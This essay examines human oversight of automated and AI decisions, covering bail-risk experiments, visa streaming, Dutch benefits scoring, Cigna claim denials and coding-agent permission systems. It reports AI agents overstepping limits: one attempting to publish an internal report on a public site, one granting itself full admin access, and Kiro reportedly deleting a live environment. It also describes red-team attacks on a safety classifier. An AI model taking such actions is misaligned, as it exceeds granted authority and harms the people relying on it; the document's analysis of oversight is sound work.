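The researchers first trained a model on the records of 47,141 defendants to predict who would be arrested again or miss a court date if released. The model used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and earlier failures to appear. It would rate a defendant who broke the terms of release as riskier than one who kept them about two times in three, an accuracy similar to that of tools in use.

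Green and Chen then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to estimate the risk for 25 defendants. Everyone read a short profile of each defendant, and about half also saw the model's estimate. Green and Chen knew what each defendant had gone on to do, and they paid more for accurate answers.

Among defendants who kept the terms of their release, people overestimated the risk in 17.7 per cent of predictions without the model's estimate and 14.8 per cent with it. The model alone did so in 10.1 per cent. Seeing the estimate improved people's predictions, but they were still less accurate than the model's own. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the estimates outperformed the model.

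Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the model. Their ratings of its accuracy had no relation to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and their ratings of its fairness had no relation to the difference in its errors between black and white defendants. People who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

Human review did not remove racial bias either. When the model's estimate was higher than the one unaided people gave, participants moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. They also predicted a higher risk than the model did in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants, compared with 22 per cent for white defendants. This second difference seems to come from double counting. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with prior arrests and convictions, which the model had already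 taken into account. Black defendants in the data had more of these on average.

The experiment's main limit is that the participants weren't judges. They also had almost no information that the model lacked, since the profiles added only race and gender to its five facts. They could improve on its predictions only by weighing the same facts better. A judge might know that a defendant missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital, and so have a good reason to correct the score. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about reviewers who see only a summary than about those who can investigate.

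In further experiments by Green and Chen on pretrial release and lending, seeing a risk score made people more averse to risk as well as more biased, according to a NeurIPS talk summary, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Scores therefore appear to affect how people weigh a risk as well as how they estimate it. Two officials may agree that a borrower has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting and still disagree about whether to lend. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that if officials behaved the same way, showing them scores could change public policy without any democratic decision to do so.

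Later research has not shown human correction to be much more dependable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which draws on studies published up to 2025, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) conclude that people who oversee AI can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively and add their own errors and biases. They distinguish catching errors from a harder goal, synergy, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone.

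By that standard, the participants in *Disparate Interactions* failed, because the model did better without them. Anthropic's testers would have added six blocked commands to auto mode's 937, though any harmless commands they also stopped would count against that gain. MASAI doesn't show whether radiologists meet the standard in screening, because it compared the combination of software and radiologists with two radiologists, not with software alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, software alone found about 2 per cent fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

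### When the automation stops working

The experiments described so far concern a system that keeps running and is sometimes wrong. Older research covers what happens when automation breaks down and a person has to take over. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used the four task stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, and counted automation as greater when the machine did more at a given stage or took over a later one.

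The scores below, on a scale from −1 to 1, show how consistently each result rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much. Performance in normal conditions rose (0.51), while performance after a breakdown fell (−0.34), as did people's awareness of what was going on (−0.29). Workload also tended to fall, but this result just missed statistical significance. Some of the individual experiments found no loss.

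The harm appeared most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. At the shop, the agent would make that move if it went from setting out the order history and returns policy to proposing a £5,000 refund for the manager to approve. A manager who only approves proposals may be slow to work out refunds herself if the agent stops working. The level "a person approves" would then overstate her ability to take over.

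It's less clear how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Results can be mixed even for a single technology. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report this for earlier research on partly automated cars, where some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving.

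### Why reviewers did so much better in some trials

Rare errors are hard to catch, but rarity can't explain why Anthropic's testers missed a larger share than the radiologists did. In MASAI's comparison group, about seven women in 1,000 had a cancer detected at screening or within the next two years, and the radiologists found 73.8 per cent of those cancers. The testers saw one dangerous command among a few dozen prompts and usually approved it.

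A radiologist's clearance is therefore much better evidence than a tester's approval. A woman in the comparison group had roughly a one in 150 chance of a known cancer before the reading and about a one in 560 chance of an interval cancer after it. If a refund had a similar chance of being wrong, approval by a reviewer who caught errors at the testers' rate would hardly change that chance.

Reading images was the radiologists' job, and they had trained for years to look for one thing, whereas each prompt interrupted the testers' work on a coding task. Most of the radiologists read thousands of examinations a year, so the number of reviews may matter less than what else the reviewer is trying to do. There is also a hint that the radiologists improved during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women in MASAI, when detection was about 20 per cent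 higher with the software. The increase for the whole trial was 29 per cent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software, although the two figures are close enough for chance to explain the difference.

The reviewers also had different information. The radiologists had the images, whereas Green and Chen's participants had almost nothing the model hadn't already used. None of these experiments varied workload, rarity and information one at a time, so they can't show which matters most. They do show that reviewers can catch most errors in one system and very few in another, even when both systems require a person's approval.

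An assignment rule can affect how often a reviewer sees an error. MASAI used a score to assign two readers to a group in which cancer was more likely, and the readers knew this. If the shop's large refunds are no more likely to be wrong than its small ones, the £1,000 threshold has no such effect, and the manager would see about one wrong request in every 200. If the shop instead sent her the refunds that follow an exchange, which the agent gets wrong 4.1 per cent of the time in the earlier example, she would see about one in every 24. She would probably find it easier to stay alert, but she would no longer see the large refunds, where a single mistake costs most.

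## What records and inquiries show about systems in use

Records from ordinary use cover people doing their own work. They can show what happens when people are free to change the level of control, or when an organisation sets daily targets for its reviewers. Unlike the experiments, they rarely show which actions were wrong.

### Claude Code's users and their settings

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many approve by reflex, and its experiment with planted commands supports this. As with other approval logs, the rate alone doesn't show that review is careless.

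Users' settings are more direct evidence that many of them don't want to be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. At some point, 62 per cent of users had turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

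These choices also affect the approval rate, which covers only the prompts that still appear. If the developers who turned prompts off would have approved nearly everything, the rate would be higher than 97 per cent had they still seen the prompts. Whatever the program's designers intended, a person approves each command in only some sessions. Auto mode partly reverses these choices by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

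Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. Another weakness is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

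If the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious unrequested harm would appear in at least 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode's rate the higher one. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would still have the lower rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. It did find the same gap at every level of severity, so the result doesn't depend on how it defined "serious". Assigning users to a mode at random and grading a random sample of all their sessions would prevent both users' choice of mode and uneven flagging from skewing the comparison.

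Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. A rule based only on the type of action might have missed both, because the users had asked for an upload and for access. Comparing the action with the user's request can catch such cases, but a company naturally picks its successes as examples, and these don't show how many similar actions got through.

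Anthropic collected, graded and published all the usage figures itself. The outside firms it worked with tested the classifier, not its users. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and less deliberate.

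### Traffic lights for visa applications

Inspectors, regulators, journalists and claimants uncovered the next four cases, mostly because they suspected a problem. The cases can show how an assigned level of human control affected people, but not how often such effects occur, because systems that work well attract fewer inquiries.

From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red. An officer still decided every application, but the rating affected how much time the officer spent on it.

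David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives figures for this in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). The table combines the Croydon office's daily targets with its decisions on visit visas in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Daily target per officer | Applications decided | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
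| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

In one month, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each, according to Bolt. In a working day of the same length, Croydon's targets allowed about six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating for cases that needed little or no judgement, which more junior staff could decide at a rate of 100 a day.

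The first version of the tool that Bolt describes worked through a series of yes-or-no questions. By 2018 the tool added up scores instead. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) reports that it took account of nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel, along with a year's data on immigration abuses by people in the same groups. The Home Office said red applications appeared more likely to be refused. The tool therefore estimated what a merits check would find, so it wasn't outcome-blind by the strict definition.

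The Home Office maintained that a rating only indicated risk and didn't mean an officer should grant or refuse a visa. Bolt warned in a 2017 report that the tool might nevertheless become "a de facto decision-making tool", which the Home Office strongly disputed.

The grant rates alone can't settle this disagreement. If the tool was good at identifying weak applications, officers who never saw a rating would still have refused more of the applications it rated red. To find out how much the ratings themselves influenced officers, the Home Office could have hidden them for a random sample of applications and compared the decisions.

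It may even have had an accidental chance to do something similar. Staff in Croydon told the inspectors that someone had once temporarily deleted one question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been rated green came out amber. If officers had refused a larger share of these than of similar applications rated green, the amber rating and the closer scrutiny it brought would have caused the extra refusals. The inspectors mention the additional work but not whether refusals rose.

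Other evidence suggests that ratings influenced officers. In 2017, Croydon's managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against a rating. There were more than 3,600 of these in two months, or about 18 per working day for each of the five managers. By the time of the 2020 report, officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, and to refuse a green one if no extra checks or adverse information had come up. An officer with a daily target could therefore save time by agreeing with the tool. Managers had no specific duty to review a green application that an officer had granted, so their checks were better at finding disagreements with the tool than errors the officer and the tool shared.

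The most direct evidence comes from the files. When inspectors disputed certain decisions in 2017, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them, although it indicates only how closely to look at a case and is not a reason for the result.

But officers didn't follow the ratings mechanically. They granted almost half of the red visit applications. In the same two months, they granted 72 per cent of red settlement applications and only 62.5 per cent of amber ones. In August 2019, Bolt watched an officer check the evidence in two linked red applications and grant both. His inspectors were confident that officers didn't automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officers assessed green ones individually, since officers granted 99.5 per cent of them.

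The Home Office also judged the tool partly by whether officers agreed with it. In September 2018, an internal review of Indian applications found that officers had granted 65 per cent of red applications and 88 per cent of amber ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Agreement is a reasonable test only if the rating doesn't affect the officer's decision, because a red rating that makes an officer more likely to refuse also makes the tool look more accurate.

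### The legal challenge and the replacement

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). The case depended on whether the tool only set how closely applications were examined or also influenced the decisions. A minister had authorised closer examination of applications from certain nationalities (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). The claimants argued that the ratings went beyond this authorisation because they affected the decisions themselves. They cited the gap in grant rates and Bolt's 2017 report, though Bolt had only warned that the tool might come to make decisions and hadn't found that it already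 did.

They also argued that the tool reinforced its own ratings. The Home Office counted visa refusals among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on its list for closer scrutiny, and applicants of a listed nationality were rated red. The ratings could reinforce themselves even if officers were unbiased. Suppose that ten in every 100 applicants from each of two countries should be refused a visa. Officers who look quickly at the first country's green applications find five of the ten, and officers who spend longer on the second country's red applications find nine. The refusal figures then seem to confirm that the second country is riskier, although the same share of applicants from each country should be refused.

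The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but stopped using it on 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of an algorithmic decision system in British government, though the withdrawal left the legal question open. A refused applicant knew the decision but not how the rating had contributed to it, because the list of nationalities was secret and the Home Office never revealed the exact weights. Bolt had urged the Home Office to explain the tool and warned, in a passage quoted in EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, that secrecy would add to concerns about bias.

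The first replacement was much simpler. Staff checked four facts by hand: whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain countries, whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of their income, whether they or their sponsor had worked for the past two years, and whether they would stay for less than a month. If at least three were true, the application was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer; otherwise it was "complex" and went to a more senior one. Nationality played no part at first, but *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021 and automated much of the routing the next month.

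David Neal, Bolt's successor, found more evidence that officers decided cases on their merits. In a sample of 100 applications, inspectors saw no sign in 81 that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account. Officers explained that this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed a record of whether an officer of the right grade had decided the case. The explanation is plausible, but it means the notes don't show whether an officer used the routing as evidence or only recorded it.

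The routing affected how long applicants waited, even if it never influenced an officer's judgement. Of the applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022, it decided 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, compared with 50 per cent of the complex ones. When a junior officer passed an application to a senior colleague, the figure was 30 per cent. All standard applicants paid the same fee. In one case, the system classified applications as complex if people of a particular nationality applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified this by noting that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. Applicants like the other 94 per cent could still expect to wait longer.

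Daily targets also gave junior officers a reason not to escalate doubtful cases. The officers had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, and an application they passed to a senior colleague didn't count. An officer who escalated a case could therefore spend time on it without getting closer to the target, whereas granting the visa would count.

The rules also limit what each officer can do. According to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), junior officers can grant visas but not refuse them. If a junior officer has concerns, a senior officer must consider the application. This protects applicants from refusal by the least experienced staff, but it also means the routing determines whether the first officer to consider an application can refuse it.

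Extra checks could favour refusal too. A manager told Neal's inspectors that the checks required for one nationality had created too much work, so officers sent applications to the checking team only if they wanted to grant them, and could refuse the rest without the checks. This departed from the published policy and meant the checks could prevent a mistaken grant but not a mistaken refusal. The routing also helped staff find forgeries. In one week, Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 in applications that the system had sent to it, notably more than staff had found before.

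The Home Office states that the system is not automated decision-making and that officers must not base their assessment on the routing. It withholds some of the criteria from the public version of its guidance, so some applicants can't find out why they got a slower route. The Home Office has used similar routing for marriage and family visas since April 2025, according to its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025).

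### A Dutch score that delayed benefits

The Dutch benefits office used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to select applications for rent and childcare benefit for staff to check by hand. It ran the model every month before making payments. It held payment on the selected applications until staff had dealt with them, and the others went ahead without that check.

Officials stressed, correctly, that employees, not the model, decided who was entitled to a benefit. But being selected by the model could delay a family's payment before any decision, and it could also change the final result. Until the end of 2019, staff applied the rules strictly and could stop a childcare benefit and demand money back if certain information was missing from the claim. If two families had left out the same document and an employee checked only one of their applications, that family could lose its benefit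 while the other kept receiving payments.

In the visa case, it's hard to tell whether the rating influenced officers or only predicted their decisions. The issue is simpler in the Dutch procedure, because even an employee who never saw the score could find missing information only in an application the model had selected. The score affected who faced the strict rules, but not what the rules required.

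Staff checked as many high-scoring applications as they had time for, but they left out those in which nothing had changed and those where they were already handling an objection. The model's scores therefore didn't fully determine who was checked.

Applicants would have struggled to learn why the model had selected them. Officials later said they couldn't isolate the effect of any single indicator on a score, because the model combined many indicators that could strengthen or weaken one another. Selection in the Dutch system also depended on other applicants' scores, so the same application could wait for a check in one month and go straight to payment in another. By contrast, the shop's £5,000 refund needs approval however many other refunds there are that week.

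The score was meant to show which applications deserved a check, but the benefits office also added it to assessments by a team that reviewed signs of misuse and helped to start fraud investigations. This contradicted what officials had reported earlier.

Nationality was one of the model's indicators. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the benefits office used nationality in childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. In July 2020 it concluded that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and that it was unnecessary because the office had less intrusive options. The benefits office permanently shut down the model that month. It didn't adopt a data protection assessment of the model until March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

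Responsibility was spread among several people and organisations. The benefits office hired an analytics manager from the consultancy Deloitte from 2013 to 2016 to develop the model further and hand it over, according to inquiry testimony published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament. The office's own employees decided the cases that the model selected. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for breaches that included its handling of dual nationality. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, told parliament that the government accepted the regulator's conclusions. Years later, officials were still considering whether to compensate people for how the model had affected them.

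The risk model caused only some of the harm in the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), but strict rules and fraud investigations also harmed families. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reported that the tax office kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million.

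### Insurance claims signed in batches

The American health insurer Cigna has used software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to review claims. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna will pay for the treatment. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, one of its doctors has to sign the refusal.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records they obtained, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

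PxDx partly checks whether Cigna should pay by comparing the codes, so it isn't outcome-blind. The doctor's job is to notice what the comparison misses, such as a clinic's coding error or an unusual but valid reason for a test, and that requires opening the file. Formally, a person was involved in every refusal, but if the reporting is accurate, the software in effect decided most of them. The visa inspections don't support as strong a claim about the streaming tool, because visa officers often disagreed with it.

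Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, doesn't use artificial intelligence and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the main criticism, which concerns patients whose codes don't match. Faster payment helps only patients whose codes match, and the others may have to pay for treatment they have already had.

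Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The judge was deciding whether the patients had a case to argue, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed the claims.

### An outage and a missing approval

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system, and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment the system ran in.

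Amazon blamed the outage on user error, not AI. It said somebody had misconfigured the access controls, which gave the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region.

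The two accounts are largely compatible. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do, and Amazon explains why nothing stopped it. If both are right, the outage required a bad choice by the agent and permissions that let it act on that choice. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer might not have chosen to. "User error" therefore explains why the deletion went through, but it doesn't show that the agent's judgement was sound.

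In the visa, benefits and insurance cases, organisations could point to a person who formally made each decision. In the Kiro outage, the intended level of control may not have applied at all. According to the Financial Times, engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for such a change, and Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. An auditor who read only the default settings would have concluded that Kiro had to ask first. The auditor would need the agent's log to find out what happened, because it should show whether Kiro asked and what the engineer saw before agreeing.

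## Arguments about who answers for the result

Amazon said the Kiro outage happened because somebody had misconfigured the access controls. It is harder to say who should answer when everyone set the controls as intended. Suppose a customer returns a £1,400 sofa, and the shop's agent confuses two orders and prepares to pay the money to a stranger. Because the amount is above £1,000, the request waits for the manager. She reads the agent's summary, which names the wrong customer, and approves the payment. The payment has had the level of control that the rule assigned to it, but the stranger spends the money and can't repay it. The customer who returned the sofa waits six weeks for her refund and misses a rent payment.

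Five people or firms might have to answer for the result: the owner who wrote the rule, the contractor who entered it in the payment software, the manager who approved the payment, the assistant who runs the agent from day to day, and the company that supplied the agent. "Answer" is ambiguous. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separates deserving blame from being in a position to explain or justify what happened. The owner could owe the customer an explanation without deserving blame, and who has to pay is a separate question.

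### Five excuses

The owner of an automated refund system can say that she only decided who should review large refunds and never judged the one that went wrong. That excuses her for the individual mistake, which she couldn't have predicted, but not for the number of mistakes. If the agent prepares 1,000 large refunds a year and gets one in 200 wrong, about five will be wrong, and a manager who catches 20 per cent of errors will approve about four of them. Because the owner chose the threshold, the reviewer and the reviewer's workload, she should be able to explain why four wrong payments a year seemed acceptable, or why she never worked out the figure.

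The contractor can say that he entered the numbers the owner gave him. This is a good excuse here, because the software applied the rule correctly. It would be weaker if he had also designed the approval screen and left out the order record, since that would have made the manager's mistake more likely.

The manager can say that she had only the agent's summary and 20 seconds to read it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the same difficulty in automated warfare, where an operator in the "kill chain" may have little time and limited knowledge, and how the system presents information can bias the decision. If she had plenty of time and could have opened the order record with one click, her excuse mostly fails.

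The assistant can say that the agent seemed to be working normally and nobody asked her to check the payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a similar excuse for pilots. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent in the air. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers must also not make his check unduly difficult. On this view, the assistant's excuse holds unless she had seen earlier mix-ups and kept quiet. The excuse also fails for a manager who knew for months that she couldn't check requests properly.

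The supplier can say that the shop chose the threshold and the shop's manager approved the payment. That is a fair reply if the supplier told the owner how often the agent confuses orders and she ignored the warning. If the supplier knew about the problem and didn't tell her, the manager's approval is a poor excuse, because the supplier withheld a reason to look more closely.

A fact that excuses one person often counts against another. If the manager had too little time, the owner has to explain the workload, and if the owner relied on a false error rate, the supplier has to explain the figure. In some cases, however, everyone may have acted reasonably.

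### When nobody had enough control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that no one is responsible for what some machines do. He called this the responsibility gap, and the term is now standard. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they could know about and control. If a machine acts in ways that its makers and users can neither foresee nor control, it seems that none of them is responsible for what it does. Kozlovski gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test vehicle killed in 2018. Those who might have been responsible included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber itself. Philosophers dispute whether cases like this are true responsibility gaps or only cases where responsibility is hard to assign.

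In the shop, the argument applies to the agent more than to the assignment rule, which predictably sends a £1,400 refund to the manager. Nobody can predict which orders the agent will confuse, and the shop would have that problem under any rule.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each result. The owner knew, or could have found out, that the agent sometimes pays the wrong person, and she decided to use it. The reply works, but it establishes a weaker kind of responsibility, because deciding to run a risk is different from deciding to pay a stranger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires little more than having caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Responsibility for a risk is probably enough for a misdirected refund. It may not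 be enough when an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody was reckless, which makes the responsibility gap harder to dismiss in that case.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which someone answers for too much. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it or chose to use it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

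Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had also admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but argues that the chief and the companies are more responsible, because they chose to introduce a poorly tested system known to be inaccurate for Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

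The 96 per cent figure counts against the investigators too, if they knew it. A detective who knows that 24 matches in 25 are wrong has good reason to look for other evidence before making an arrest. The chief was wrong to use the system and the investigators were wrong to rely on it, and neither mistake excuses the other.

One way to identify a crumple zone is to ask whether a competent replacement would have done the same thing. Anthropic's testers approved the planted dangerous command 86 per cent of the time. If the shop's approval screen works similarly, firing the manager would probably achieve little, because the next manager would approve most wrong refunds too. Professional standards still matter. The coding testers' results wouldn't excuse a radiologist who cleared nearly every woman with cancer, because the radiologists in the Swedish trial found most cancers.

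### Approval as a rubber stamp

Wagner (2019) argues in *Liable, but Not in Control?* that adding a powerless reviewer to a system can change which rules apply to it. He uses "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps their decisions. Some legal safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person, without changing how it reaches its decisions. The reviewer may then be liable for decisions she doesn't control.

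One of Wagner's examples is software that analyses airline passenger records and suggests whom police should search at the border. An officer formally makes the decision, but officers may feel bound to carry out every suggested search, partly because the results help to test the software. Wagner reports that the officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no framework makes the software's developers liable. The claim that officers follow every suggestion is the weakest part of the example, because it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an average of 12 seconds for a border guard to assess a traveller, but that figure is for ordinary checks, not responses to the software.

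Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The person has little time.
- She isn't well qualified for the task.
- She bears a lot of liability if something goes wrong.
- She gets little support with demanding or distressing work.
- She has to adapt to the system, which wasn't designed around her needs.
- She lacks relevant information.
- She has little authority to change the decision, or rarely uses it.

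If the reports about Cigna are accurate, its doctors' 1.2-second refusals clearly meet the first and sixth signs. Other signs can mislead on their own. A surgeon, for example, bears a lot of liability but also has a lot of control. A manager who sees one wrong refund in 200 should agree with the agent about 99.5 per cent of the time, so rare disagreement doesn't show that she approves refunds without checking them. Whether she had the time, information and authority to disagree is better evidence.

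Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too. Employers would then gain less by adding a powerless reviewer and might give reviewers more time and training. He also rejects the assumption that either the person or the machine must be at fault, and points to the "just culture" required under European aviation rules. This protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. In the shop, the same approach would protect a manager who made an ordinary mistake on a poor screen, and give her a reason to report the screen's faults before somebody lost £1,400.

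### When procedure replaces substance

If the sofa customer asks why the shop paid a stranger and the shop replies that its manager approved the payment, it has described the procedure without explaining the mistake. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns of a similar problem in European policy on automated legal decisions. Human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to introduce and observe, but it can become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Koulu compares oversight with what people contribute to legal decisions, such as a sense of proportion, the prevention of gross injustice and the feeling of having been heard.

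An outcome-blind rule is procedural by design, which isn't a fault in itself. The £1,000 threshold can refer a refund request to someone who will judge it properly. A procedure can also help when the decision is wrong, because a customer who can speak to the manager has a better chance of getting the mistake corrected. Koulu's criticism applies when an organisation presents compliance with the rule as proof that the decision was right.

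Green makes a related argument about policy. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Agencies can also describe the algorithm in whichever way suits them. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

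Green's remedy has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify it in writing. It has to show that the use doesn't cross a line such as violating fundamental rights, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. It also needs evidence that any planned human oversight works. Second, the agency must publish this justification, and the public must review and approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Leaders would then have to defend their decision before a front-line employee could take the blame for it.

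The Swedish screening trial, published after Green's article, shows that people can review some difficult cases well. This limits his general claim about oversight but supports his remedy, which requires evidence about the particular task. For the shop, similar evidence would include the share of errors the manager catches.

Green also claims that even reliable oversight would reduce the accountability of agency leaders. This is most convincing when a use is wrong no matter how accurate the system is, as with unjustified surveillance, because better review makes a bad policy easier to defend. It is less convincing for refunds. If the manager catches nearly every mistake, the owner has less to answer for because she has reduced the harm.

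Public approval could become the kind of empty procedure Koulu describes if few people read the justification or the agency controls all the evidence. It also doesn't settle who answers for a particular mistake.

### Which rules allow meaningful human control

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. People still disagree about what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of work on health care, found no consistent set of conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, were among the most prominent.

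A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons people have, and would change if those reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, an agent that pays whenever a message contains the word "faulty" might get most refunds right without tracking whether the shop owes the money.

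Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Kozlovski adds that an organisation can't satisfy this condition just by naming someone. That person also needs suitable training, and the system must allow her to act on her responsibility.

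Both conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and software, so a system can meet them even if it includes a rule that does not judge outcomes. The table shows what different assignment rules contribute.

| Rule sends an action to a person when | Reason it responds to | What it can miss | Who could understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is large | Avoiding large losses | Whether the shop owes the money | The owner, without technical help |
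| Nobody can easily undo it | Preventing lasting harm | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices | Someone who knows how recovery works in practice |
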